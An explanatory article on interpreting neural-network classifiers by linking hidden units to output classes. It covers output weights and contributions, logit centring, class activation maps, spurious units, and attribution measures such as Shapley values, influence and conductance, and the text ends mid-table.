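# Explaining a classifier's decisions by linking hidden units to output classes

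## From hidden units to a class decision

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence, a sound recording or a row of measurements, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. For example, in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) trained one that takes 13 medical indicators of a patient and returns a high or low risk of heart attack. A neural-network classifier calculates its answer in stages, producing intermediate numbers whose meanings nobody specified in advance. The heart model has 50 of these numbers, and large image classifiers have many thousands. Explaining such a classifier's decisions from the inside means finding out what the intermediate numbers track and how each one pushes the answer toward some classes and away from others.

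### A network small enough to compute by hand

The intermediate numbers come from hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies each number from the stage before it by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. One common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The function's output for a given input is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so only the activations change from input to input.

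Units at the same stage of a network form a layer. In a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, a unit is one channel. Each channel applies a small filter at every position of the image, producing a map of activations that analysts usually reduce to its mean or maximum. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" more broadly, for any part of a network that yields one number per input and could have a meaning of its own, but single neurons and single channels are the simplest and most common cases.

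The output layer follows the last hidden layer and has one output class node for each class. Each node computes a score called a logit by multiplying each of the last hidden layer's activations by its weight to that class, adding up the results, and adding a bias. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method for explaining image models, starts from this same structure of hidden layers followed by a linear layer with one logit per class. A final function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that ends in two hidden layers of 4,096 units each and 1,000 class nodes.

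Suppose a small classifier has four units in its last hidden layer, three output classes, and all biases set to zero. For a photograph of a dog in the snow, the last hidden layer produces the activations in the top row.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | | |
| Weight to husky | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.52 |
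| Weight to wolf | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 2.4 | 0.47 |
| Weight to truck | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.0 | −1.15 | 0.01 |

The logits come from multiplying down the columns and adding along the rows:

- husky: 2.4 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 = 2.5
- wolf: 1.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 = 2.4
- truck: −1.0 + 0.05 − 0.2 + 0 = −1.15

Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 12.18, 11.02 and 0.32, and then divides each result by their total, 23.52. Husky gets the highest probability, about 0.52, slightly ahead of the next class at about 0.47.

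Each product in those sums, such as the 2.4 that unit 1 adds to husky, is the unit's contribution to that logit. A link is a broader term for any measured relation between a unit and an output class. For a unit in the last hidden layer, the measure can be the weight connecting it to the class. Another measure is the drop in accuracy on a class after ablation, which means removing the unit's effect, usually by setting its activation to zero. Two measures can disagree, so a claim about a link is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

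### Three questions that sound like one

Suppose also that unit 1 responds to snow. What a unit responds to, which classes it affects, and why this particular input got this class are separate questions. Saying that the classifier chose husky because the unit detected snow and huskies live in snow conflates them.

If we swap the husky weights with the wolf weights and leave every hidden layer unchanged, unit 1 still responds to snow, and its activation for the photograph is still 2.0. But it now supports wolf more than husky, and the network's answer changes to wolf, 2.5 against 2.4. Studying the pictures that activate unit 1 would not reveal the swap, because what a unit responds to depends on the weights before it, while its effect on the classes depends on the weights after it.

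Knowing how a unit affects the classes doesn't explain an individual decision either. Unit 4 has the second-largest weight to husky and the largest weight to truck, but its activation for this photograph is zero, so it adds nothing to any logit. "Unit 4 supports husky" correctly describes the weights but doesn't help explain why this dog was classified as a husky.

In real networks, too, what a unit responds to is separate from which classes it supports. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a version of VGG-16, a convolutional network, that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Unit 150 in its last convolutional layer responds to airplanes, although "airplane" is not one of the classes and the training images had no object labels. The related classes are airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway,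 and photographs in those classes don't always contain a plane. So we can't tell from the unit's response to airplanes which of the five classes it supports, or how strongly.

Finding out which classes a hidden unit matters to requires measuring its effect on each class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, did this for a unit that responds to beds in a scene-classifying AlexNet. When they ablated the unit, accuracy over all classes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on "youth hostel" and by 15% on "bedroom". Most people would have guessed that "bedroom" would be affected, but probably few would have expected a larger drop for "youth hostel".

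A unit-level explanation describes what a single unit responds to, such as "Unit 1 responds to snow." A class-level explanation describes how units affect the output classes, such as "By its output weights, unit 1 supports husky and wolf and opposes truck." It can also start from a class and list the few units that class draws on. Both example sentences are global, meaning that they describe the network in general. A local explanation concerns one input, so getting one from either sentence requires the activations for that input.

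According to Oikarinen and colleagues, most published explanations of units are input-based, meaning they approximate the function from the input to the unit's activation. Explanations of a unit's effect on the output are a separate type, and the evaluation methods that Oikarinen and colleagues compare do not cover them. Much of the literature on "explaining neurons" is therefore about the first half of the path from input to class.

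### Why a unit rarely stands for one thing

The three questions would have the same answer if every unit matched one concept, meaning a property people can name, and every concept belonged to one class, but mostly this isn't so. Networks tend to use distributed coding, in which many units together represent one thing and each unit helps represent many. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, traces this idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986.

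*Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, 2026) gives a very small example, a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden units. The first turns on when at least one input is 1, and the second only when both are. The first is therefore active for both inputs in class 1, but also for (1, 1), which belongs to class 0. The second is active for (1, 1) but not for (0, 0), the other input in class 0. Neither unit alone identifies a class, but the pattern "first on, second off" occurs for exactly the inputs in class 1. Labbaf and colleagues raise the same concern when they object that unit-by-unit analysis misses the dependencies between units.

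Gale and colleagues searched a full-size network, AlexNet, for single units that reliably detect one class. They recorded about 5,200 units in three hidden layers on more than 700,000 correctly classified photographs and found none. Even the most selective units missed many members of their class, fired for many non-members, or both. Earlier reports of "object detectors" used a weaker test, in which researchers took the 60 images that activated a unit most and counted how many showed the same thing. If 50 of the 60 show lamps, the unit scores 0.83 and counts as a lamp detector, though it may not respond to most of the lamps in the collection. The stricter test also has a limit, since a unit that detected snow perfectly would fail it because there is no class called "snow". This matters because useful units often detect concepts that are not classes. The four units most important for "ski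 resort" in the VGG-16 scene network detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, and Bau and colleagues found that the units that best match a nameable concept are the ones important to many classes.

Some units are hard to label with even a single concept. Barez and colleagues call a unit polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and intervening on those activations changes the network's behaviour on both. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) illustrates this with a unit that activates on three-armed spiral galaxies and also on stray light from an overexposed star nearby. An observed case, similar to the husky photograph, is unit 136 in a late layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that this unit activates most on snow and skiing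 and less strongly on dog-like animals, so a label based only on the top images would be "snow" and would miss the animals.

When Oikarinen and Weng set the units of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time, the 100 images that most activated a unit accounted on average for only about 1.5% of the unit's total effect on the network's performance. Looking beyond those images tends to complicate descriptions such as "Unit 1 responds to snow".

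Researchers have not settled why polysemantic units arise. According to the leading account, superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so features must overlap. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, pointing out that polysemantic units appear even when there are enough units for all the features, as Lecomte and colleagues reported in 2024. Newer networks still have polysemantic units. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) show one in the last layer of DINOv2, a large vision model. Unrelated concepts usually reach a unit by different routes, so their remedy is to group the unit's strongest activations by which units in the preceding layer caused them. They then divide its incoming weights among several new subunits, one per group, so that the subunits add up exactly to the original. The better-known remedy, a sparse autoencoder, is a second network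 trained to rewrite a layer's activations as sparse combinations of learned features, but the rewriting loses some information.

Single units are still reasonable things to study, because functions like the ReLU act on each unit separately and not on random mixtures of units. Consistent with this, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that units line up with nameable concepts better than random mixtures do. *QPM* (2025) presents an image classifier that represents the American Crow, for example, by five units. It raises the possibility that a unit has several meanings across all the bird species but only one in the neighbourhood of a given species. If this holds more widely, it may be possible to say what a unit means for a particular class even when it has no single meaning across all classes.

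### The order of the work

With the parts in place, the job runs as follows.

1. Choose a layer. The last hidden layer is the easiest, because only multiplication and addition separate it from the logits. Units in earlier layers affect the classes through everything that comes after them.
2. Measure the links between units and classes, each with its sign. The four-unit network has 12 output weights. AlexNet has about four million between its last hidden layer and its class nodes, so in practice one keeps the strongest.
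3. Name the linked units by finding a concept that separates the inputs that activate a unit strongly from those that don't.
4. Check the links by changing or removing units and watching whether the class scores move as predicted. This is a test of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes.
5. Word the explanation, unit by unit or by class. The class-level wording may be easier to follow.
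6. Test it with people, for example by asking them to predict the classifier's answer on new inputs. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, considered prediction tasks combined with interviews a promising way to learn what users have understood.

Measuring comes before naming because there is no need to name a unit that has little effect on any class of interest. The test with people comes last because people can find an explanation clear and convincing even when it is false of the network. Step 4 is meant to catch such explanations before that test.

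How much of this a person needs depends on their role. A developer looking for errors needs to find the links between units and classes that shouldn't be there. If unit 1 really responds to snow, the developer can next test the classifier on a picture of a husky on a lawn. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) takes this approach to image classifiers in farming, where the surroundings are suspected of influencing the answer. It names units at three depths of the network using descriptions of the context in image patches.

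Good test scores may not be enough for an auditor who has to vouch for someone else's classifier. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but can't verify that it is absent, and that explaining how a behaviour comes about requires looking inside the model. They add that this work is slow and expensive, so an auditor will want to focus on the few classes where a mistake would do the most damage.

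A person affected by a decision usually wants a much smaller explanation. A patient whom the heart model puts at high risk needs an explanation of their own case, in words a doctor could repeat, rather than a catalogue of 50 units.

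## Reading the links from the output weights

The classifier computes each class score from the last hidden layer using only multiplication and addition, so we can calculate exactly how much each unit in that layer adds to each score without running an experiment.

### The sum behind a class score

For any class c, the logit is

logit(c) = bias(c) + Σ weight(i, c) × activation(i)

where Σ means adding up over every unit i in the last hidden layer. The units' contributions and the bias add up to the logit with no remainder. In the four-unit network, unit 1 supplies 2.4 of husky's 2.5. It would be misleading to call that 96% of the evidence, because contributions have signs. Units 1 and 3 together supply 2.7, and unit 2 takes 0.2 back.

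The difference between two classes' logits determines which of the two the classifier favors. Husky's logit alone doesn't explain why the classifier chose husky, since unit 1 also adds 1.8 to wolf's logit. After softmax, the ratio of two classes' probabilities equals e raised to the difference between their logits. For husky and wolf, the difference is 0.1, and e^0.1 is about 1.11, the ratio of 0.52 to 0.47. Both logits are sums over the same units, so we can subtract them unit by unit.

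| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to husky | 2.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Contribution to wolf | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Husky minus wolf | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

How much a unit favours husky depends on which class husky is compared with. Unit 2 looked minor in husky's own sum, but it almost cancels unit 1 when husky is compared with wolf. Unit 3 supports husky and wolf equally, so it does not affect the choice between them. Against truck, unit 3 favours husky by 0.5 and unit 1 favours it by 3.4.

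### What a weight leaves out

Unit 4 adds nothing for this photograph, but its activation might reach 1.0 on another, where it would add 0.8 to the husky score and 1.0 to the truck score. The weights therefore describe the classes in general, and explaining a single decision requires the contributions.

Yerrapati and colleagues interpret a network from its weights alone. Besides their two-input example, they trained a handwritten-digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units and plotted its 160 output weights as a heatmap. In the heatmap, units 2 and 3 support the digit 6 and oppose 9, while unit 1 does the reverse. Every digit has its own mixture of supporting and opposing units, so they conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on any single hidden unit. The weights make that plausible, but they didn't remove any units to test whether accuracy fell. The heatmap also leaves out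 the activations, so a unit that is usually far more active than the others could still dominate. A person can read 160 weights, but a last layer with 2,048 units and 1,000 classes has about two million. This is one reason to train sparse output layers, which give each class only a few non-zero weights.

Weights are also hard to compare across units because their size depends partly on an arbitrary scale. If we double the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit, its activation doubles. If we then halve its output weights, the network gives the same answers as before on every input. The unit's entries in the heatmap are now half as large, but its contributions are unchanged, which is a good reason to compare units by contribution.

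Much work on shrinking networks treats the largest weights as the most important. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* They ranked every weight in a trained network by absolute size, across all layers, then set weights to zero one at a time and ranked them again by the loss of accuracy. The paper uses "neuron" to mean a single connection, so removing one is a much smaller change than ablating a whole unit. On the two main image datasets, the largest tenth of the weights and the most important tenth overlapped by at most about 25%. About 10% would be expected by chance, so size does carry some information. On a third dataset, of price charts for futures contracts, the overlap was 42%.

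The largest weights clearly matter as a group. When Chen and colleagues removed the largest tenth from two ResNets trained on small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell to about chance, and 20 rounds of retraining did not restore it. Most of the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The low overlap between the rankings by size and by effect is weaker evidence than it seems. Removing one connection from a large network hardly changes its accuracy, so the ranking by effect is noisy, as they acknowledge, and noise would lower the overlap even if larger weights were more important. They also report no estimates of variance. In the sum above, an output weight times an activation is still exactly a unit's contribution to a logit, but the study gives a reason not to keep only the largest weights and assume that the rest don't matter.

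### Why a raw contribution is not unique

A hidden unit's contribution to a class's logit doesn't by itself show how the unit affects that class's probability, because the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Adding the same amount t to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax by e^t, and this factor cancels when softmax divides by the total.

Suppose we subtract 2 from each of unit 1's output weights. For the photograph of the dog, its contributions change as follows:

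- husky: from 2.4 to −1.6
- wolf: from 1.8 to −2.2
- truck: from −1.0 to −5.0

Every logit falls by 4, and the probabilities remain 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01. On any other input, every logit falls by twice unit 1's activation, so the two networks give identical probabilities on every input. Yet unit 1 seems to support husky strongly in one network and oppose it in the other. The difference between its contributions to husky and wolf is 0.6 in both.

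*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that the amount added to the logits can also vary arbitrarily with the input, so the gradient of a logit (how fast it changes as the input changes) is arbitrary too. It concludes that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", and observes that a large share of work on explaining networks relies on them. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on an image classifier altered to add the same quantity, computed from a late layer's activations, to every logit. Heatmaps meant to locate a soccer ball became strongly distorted when computed from the logits, but stayed the same when computed from the probabilities.

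One repair is to compare two classes, as in the husky and wolf table. Another is to centre the weights. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which describes DeepLIFT, a method for dividing a network's output among the units behind it, gives the reason in its simplest form: a unit with equal weights to all classes has no effect on the probabilities, however active it is. Its remedy is to subtract from each weight the unit's mean weight over all classes. A later account of DeepLIFT, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), subtracts the mean contribution instead, which comes to the same thing in the last layer. For the four-unit network, centring gives these weights:

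| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weight, before centring | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Centred weight to husky | 0.67 | −0.50 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Centred weight to wolf | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.73 |
| Centred weight to truck | −1.03 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.47 |

Unit 4's weight to husky shrinks from 0.8 to 0.27 because unit 4 supports truck even more. The centred weights would be the same if we had started from the altered network.

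Centring treats all rivals alike, so truck counts as much as wolf, although the classifier was never close to choosing truck. Starting from the probability instead of the logit corrects for this. As a unit's activation rises, the logarithm of husky's probability changes at a rate equal to the unit's weight to husky minus the average of its weights to all classes, with each class counted in proportion to its probability. For unit 1 this rate is only 1.2 − 1.04, or 0.16, because the unit supports wolf, husky's main rival, almost as much as husky. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examines a method that, for this reason, computes explanations from the softmax output. The reviewers reimplemented the method with some corrections, extended it to vision transformers (a newer design of image model), and found that it better explained why one class ranked above the others.

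The reason to stay with logits is that probabilities saturate. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* gives the example of an output that squashes x₁ + x₂ into the range from 0 to 1, starting from 0.5 when both are zero. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the output is already almost 1, so x₁ gets a contribution of only 0.5 and would get no more at 100. The rate for husky's log-probability similarly shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident. Taking the difference between two classes' contributions avoids both problems, so it is the safer choice whenever there is an obvious rival class.

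The arbitrary part may be small in a network nobody has tampered with. In standard training, each step changes a unit's output weights by amounts that sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent doesn't change their mean. Weight decay, which is often added to shrink all weights, pulls the mean towards zero. Raw and centred contributions can then be close, but other training methods don't guarantee this, and checking takes one subtraction per weight.

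### The same sum, position by position

Many convolutional networks take the mean of each activation map in the last convolutional layer before applying the output weights. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, pointed out that one can do the adding in a different order. Instead of averaging each map and then weighting the averages, we can weight the maps, add them together, and leave the positions separate. The result is a class activation map, which has one value for each position:

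map(c, position) = Σ weight(i, c) × activation(i, position)

The sum of these values over all positions gives the logit, apart from the bias (which Zhou and colleagues set to zero) and a constant factor for averaging. Suppose unit 1's map has four positions, with values of 0 and 0 in the upper half of the photograph and 3 and 5 in the lower half, where the snow lies. Their mean is 2.0, the activation used so far. Unit 1's contribution of 2.4 to the husky logit divides into 0, 0, 0.9 and 1.5, so all of it comes from the lower half.

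The method needs a network with exactly one output layer after the averaging. AlexNet and others of that period had more, so Zhou and colleagues replaced the extra layers and retrained, which lowered accuracy by 1 to 2% in most cases. AlexNet's error rose the most, from 42.6% to 51.1%, until they added two convolutional layers and brought it down to 44.9%. The maps depend on the class, as they should. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

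To test the maps, Zhou and colleagues drew boxes around the highlighted regions and compared them with boxes drawn by people. A version of GoogLeNet trained only on class labels had an error of 37.1%, not far from the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with boxes. A GoogLeNet trained with boxes reached 26.7%. These figures show that the maps are good at finding objects, but not that they describe the classifier. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, a faithful map will highlight the snow and do badly on this test. The positions are also coarser than they look, because earlier layers mix neighbouring parts of the image and the activation at one position in the last layer can depend on pixels well outside it.

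Class activation maps have the same ambiguity as raw contributions. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, show that adding the same constant to one unit's weights for every class doesn't change the probabilities but adds a multiple of that unit's map to the heatmap. An analyst could therefore brighten or dim any region where the unit is active. Many versions of the method set negative values to zero before display, so lowering the weights can make a highlighted region disappear.

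Oh and Noh propose a second output layer, trained to give a separate yes-or-no answer for each class, and draw the maps from that layer while the original one still does the classifying. They tested the maps by keeping only the highlighted parts of an image and measuring how far the predicted class's score fell. The average fall shrank from 44% to 14% for a ResNet-50 sorting birds into 200 species, but with the basic form of the method it grew from 31% to 44% for a VGG-16 sorting cars, so the new layer doesn't always improve the maps. Another objection is that the new layer's weights, though they may be easier to interpret, didn't produce the decision, because that layer takes no part in the classification.

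Subtracting one class's map from another leaves the original weights unchanged. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove that adding the same pattern to every class's map changes neither the probabilities nor the difference between any two maps, whatever the pattern. These differences also determine the probability. If D(k) is the total of the map obtained by subtracting class k's map from the husky map, husky's probability is 1 divided by the sum of e^(−D(k)) over all classes. In the four-unit network, the totals are 0 for husky itself, 0.1 for wolf and 3.65 for truck, which gives 1 / (1 + 0.905 + 0.026), or 0.52 as before.

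Setpal and Liu study classifiers that depend on the background. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on photographs in which every water bird appeared by water and every land bird on land. On average, the background accounted for 46% of the prediction score. Accuracy fell from 98% to 41% on photographs with the backgrounds switched, which is worse than guessing between two classes. They then use the contrastive maps during training to penalise contributions from the background.

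### Finding the units a class depends on

A unit's contribution to a class score is calculated for one image, so linking the unit to a whole class requires an average over many images. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) averaged each last-layer unit's activation over all the training images that a network assigned to a class, then multiplied that average by the unit's weight to the class to get its mean contribution. They kept the five units with the highest mean contributions for each class. They included correctly classified images because a classifier can be right for a bad reason.

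Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 with 2,048 units in its last hidden layer, trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input. Earlier work had found that the units of such networks more often match something people can recognise. Singla and Feizi chose 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from those that several models classified best and worst, which gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a unit.

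Five crowd workers judged each pair of class and unit. They saw the five images of the class that most activated the unit, heatmaps of where the unit was active, and versions of the images altered to increase its activation. They also saw a definition of the class and three example pictures. They then decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object, or the background. The unit counted as core for that class if most workers chose the main object, and as spurious otherwise.

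The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. Spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so a longer list would probably have included more.

Five images are too few to judge a unit reliably, so for each spurious unit Singla and Feizi took the 65 images from the class that activated it most strongly. They showed new workers the five images with the highest activation and the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 units (95%), most workers agreed that the heatmaps focused on the same thing in both groups. This supports the labels within a class, but a unit may respond to something different in images of other classes.

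A spurious link matters more if other classifiers share it. Singla and Feizi used the heatmaps to add mild noise to selected regions of images, then tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on the noisy images. On "drake", a class of male ducks, the network was right 95.4% of the time without noise. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, cut its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, cut it by at most 4.6%. In 34 of the 93 classes, some spurious region mattered more than some core region by at least 20%. Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

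The drake result is good evidence because it comes from changing the images, not just from reading the weights. The ranking that led to it is less reliable because it uses raw weights. A unit that is active on nearly every image and has similar weights to all classes could rank high while barely affecting the probabilities. Centring the weights would remove such units from the list with almost no extra work.

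### Contrasting two similar classes

Lists made separately for two similar classes can be nearly identical. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) found this with two sled dog breeds, the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky. To explain a class, they collect about 500 images that the network assigns to it and keep the positions in a hidden layer that contribute positively. They then factor the activations at those positions into four recurring patterns across units and illustrate each pattern with small crops from training images.

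An explanation can be checked by joining one crop for each pattern into a single picture and seeing whether the network assigns it to the class. With an ordinary ResNet-50, this worked for 996 of the 1,000 classes. Because some crops might already show the object, a second test used only crops that the network did not assign to the class on their own. This still worked for 911 classes. In one example, the network classified four separate crops as a jack-o'-lantern, a volleyball, another volleyball and a horizontal bar, but classified the joined picture as a basketball with 96% confidence.

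The malamute class failed the test in a ResNet-50 trained to withstand altered inputs. The joined picture scored 0.42 for husky and only 0.26 for malamute, and the crops for both classes showed mostly dog faces. So Herdt and Otero Baguer trained a small linear classifier to separate the activations that support malamute from those that support husky. They then looked for patterns only among activations on the malamute side, giving more weight to those further from the boundary. The new picture scored 0.81 for malamute, and three of its four patterns showed grass.

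This suggests that the network treats grass as evidence for malamutes, so the researchers pasted a patch of grass into 128 photographs that it had classified as huskies. The average probability of malamute rose from 0.080 to 0.100, and that of husky fell from 0.165 to 0.117. A black patch of the same size lowered both slightly, to 0.071 and 0.143, so covering part of the picture doesn't explain the result. The effect of grass was small, and husky stayed ahead on average. A patch showing a dog's tail had a larger effect, raising malamute to 0.155, even though grass filled most of the explanation.

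They applied the same contrast to a model for microscope images of skin tissue, where basal cell carcinoma and trichoblastoma look much alike. Separate explanations of the two tumours again showed similar patterns. Contrasting them highlighted the epidermis, the outer layer of the skin, as evidence for carcinoma. This fits the medical literature they cite, in which basal cell carcinoma is sometimes attached to the epidermis and trichoblastoma never is.

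To test the direction found by the linear classifier, Herdt and Otero Baguer took images of one class and shifted their activations towards another, trying ten distances and keeping the best. In the last convolutional layer of the ordinary ResNet-50, the average probability of the second class rose from about 0 to 0.995. A high probability is easy to reach in this layer because only averaging and the output weights follow it. Moving along the difference between two classes' output weights must therefore raise one logit relative to the other, and a trained direction has the same effect if it points roughly the same way. In an earlier layer, which is followed by non-linear functions, the same test reached an average of only 0.375, and the results varied widely between pairs of classes.

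## Tracing links from earlier layers

No single weight connects a unit in an earlier layer to a class node. The unit's activation first passes through other units, and each ReLU on the way can block its effect. How much the unit matters therefore depends on the other units' activations, and the exact sum used in the last layer no longer applies. Several measures can be used instead, and they can give different results for the same unit and input.

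### Two small networks that separate the measures

Suppose two networks each have two units, with activations a₁ and a₂, and one class score:

- AND network: score = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)
- OR network: score = 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂)

When the activations are 0 or 1, the AND network scores 1 only if both units are active, and the OR network scores 1 if at least one is. If both activations are 1, both networks score 1.

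In the AND network, setting either activation to zero drops the score from 1 to 0, so each unit seems to account for the whole score, and the two losses add up to 2. In the OR network, removing either unit leaves the score at 1, so both units look useless, even though removing both drops the score to 0. The gradient has the same problem. It is 1 for each unit in the AND network and 0 for each unit in the OR network, where the input to the ReLU is −1 and a small change in either activation has no effect.

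Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a payoff among cooperating players. Calculating them here means removing both units, putting them back one at a time, and recording how much the score rises each time. A unit's Shapley value is the average rise when it is put back, taken over all possible orders.

| Order of return | AND: unit 1 | AND: unit 2 | OR: unit 1 | OR: unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
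| Unit 1, then unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2, then unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The values add up to the score that the two units produce together. But they are the same for both networks, even though the AND network needs both units and the OR network needs only one. Another number, calculated for the pair, distinguishes the networks: the score with both units, minus the score with unit 1 alone, minus the score with unit 2 alone, plus the score with neither. This number is 1 for the AND network, where the units depend on each other, and −1 for the OR network, where they duplicate each other.

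### Gradient times activation

The cheapest measure multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient of the class score:

score(j) = a(j) × ∂F/∂a(j)

Here F is the class score and ∂F/∂a(j) is how fast the score changes as unit j's activation changes. We run the network forward on the input, store the activations, and run one backward pass from F to get the gradient for every unit in every layer. For a convolutional unit, we multiply the activation by the gradient at each position of its map and add up the results. In the last hidden layer, the gradient of a logit is the output weight, so activation times gradient equals the unit's contribution to the logit.

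As with contributions, it is best to use the difference between two logits as F, both here and in the other gradient-based measures.

In earlier layers, the measure can be wrong because it uses the slope at one point as if the slope were the same all the way down to an activation of zero. Suppose a unit has activation a = 1.1 and the score is ReLU(a − 1). The score is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so the unit is credited with 1.1, eleven times the score. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes this error and the opposite one, in which a unit gets zero because its effect has levelled off. The second error occurs in the OR network.

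### Influence and the choice of question

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, leave out the activation and average the gradient over a set of inputs:

influence(j) = average of ∂q/∂a(j) over inputs drawn from P

The analyst chooses a layer, a quantity q to explain, and a distribution of inputs P. If P is a single photograph, influence is the plain gradient. If P is all the photographs of huskies, influence describes the class. Setting q to the husky score minus the wolf score shows which units most affect the choice between the two classes. Leino and colleagues used this method to compare "sports car" with "convertible" in VGG-16. In most of their example photographs, the most influential channel in a middle layer picked out the top of the car.

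The influence of a unit in the last hidden layer on a logit is the output weight connecting them. Unit 4 in the four-unit network therefore has an influence of 0.8 on the husky logit, even though its activation is zero for the photograph of the dog. Influence measures how much the logit would change if the unit's activation rose slightly, not how much the unit contributed to it.

This difference led to a dispute between the two groups. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a unit with activation −1 that passes straight to the output. The output is −1, but the unit's influence is +1, which they consider the wrong sign. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures sensitivity, so influences need not add up to the output. Both numbers are correct, because raising the activation would raise the output, and the unit did lower the output compared with an activation of zero. For explaining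 a decision the network has already made, the amount supplied, here −1, is usually more useful.

### Conductance

Conductance, the measure that Dhamdhere and colleagues propose, follows the class score as the input changes gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. If α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, the formula is

conductance(j) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a(j) × da(j)/dα dα

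The first factor is how fast the score changes with the unit's activation, and the second is how fast that activation changes along the path. In practice, the integral becomes a sum:

1. Choose a baseline input.
2. Make a series of blends between the baseline and the input, for example 50.
3. At each blend, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the unit's activation, and the change in that activation since the previous blend.
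4. Multiply the two numbers at each blend and add up the products.

The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score, just as contributions add up to a logit.

If both activations rise together from 0 to 1, conductance matches the Shapley values in the small networks. In the AND network, the slope is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so each unit gets 0.5. In the OR network, the slope is 1 and then 0, which also gives each unit 0.5. But if unit 1 reaches 1 before unit 2 starts to rise, unit 1 gets 0 and unit 2 gets 1 in the AND network, which is only one row of the Shapley table. Conductance follows a single path, and that path depends on the baseline. Some blends may also be unlike anything in the training data, and the network may behave oddly on them.

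Dhamdhere and colleagues computed conductance in a way that scaled poorly, so they limited one test to 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) avoids much of this computation by showing that a unit's total conductance equals integrated gradients, an existing method for scoring input features, applied to the hidden layer. One backward pass per blend is then enough to score every unit in the layer. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses this faster version to find important units in a network that ranks texts for search.

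To test the measures, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed units one at a time and correlated each measure with the resulting drop in the class score. They used GoogLeNet for images and a smaller convolutional network that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

| Correlation with the drop in score | Images | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
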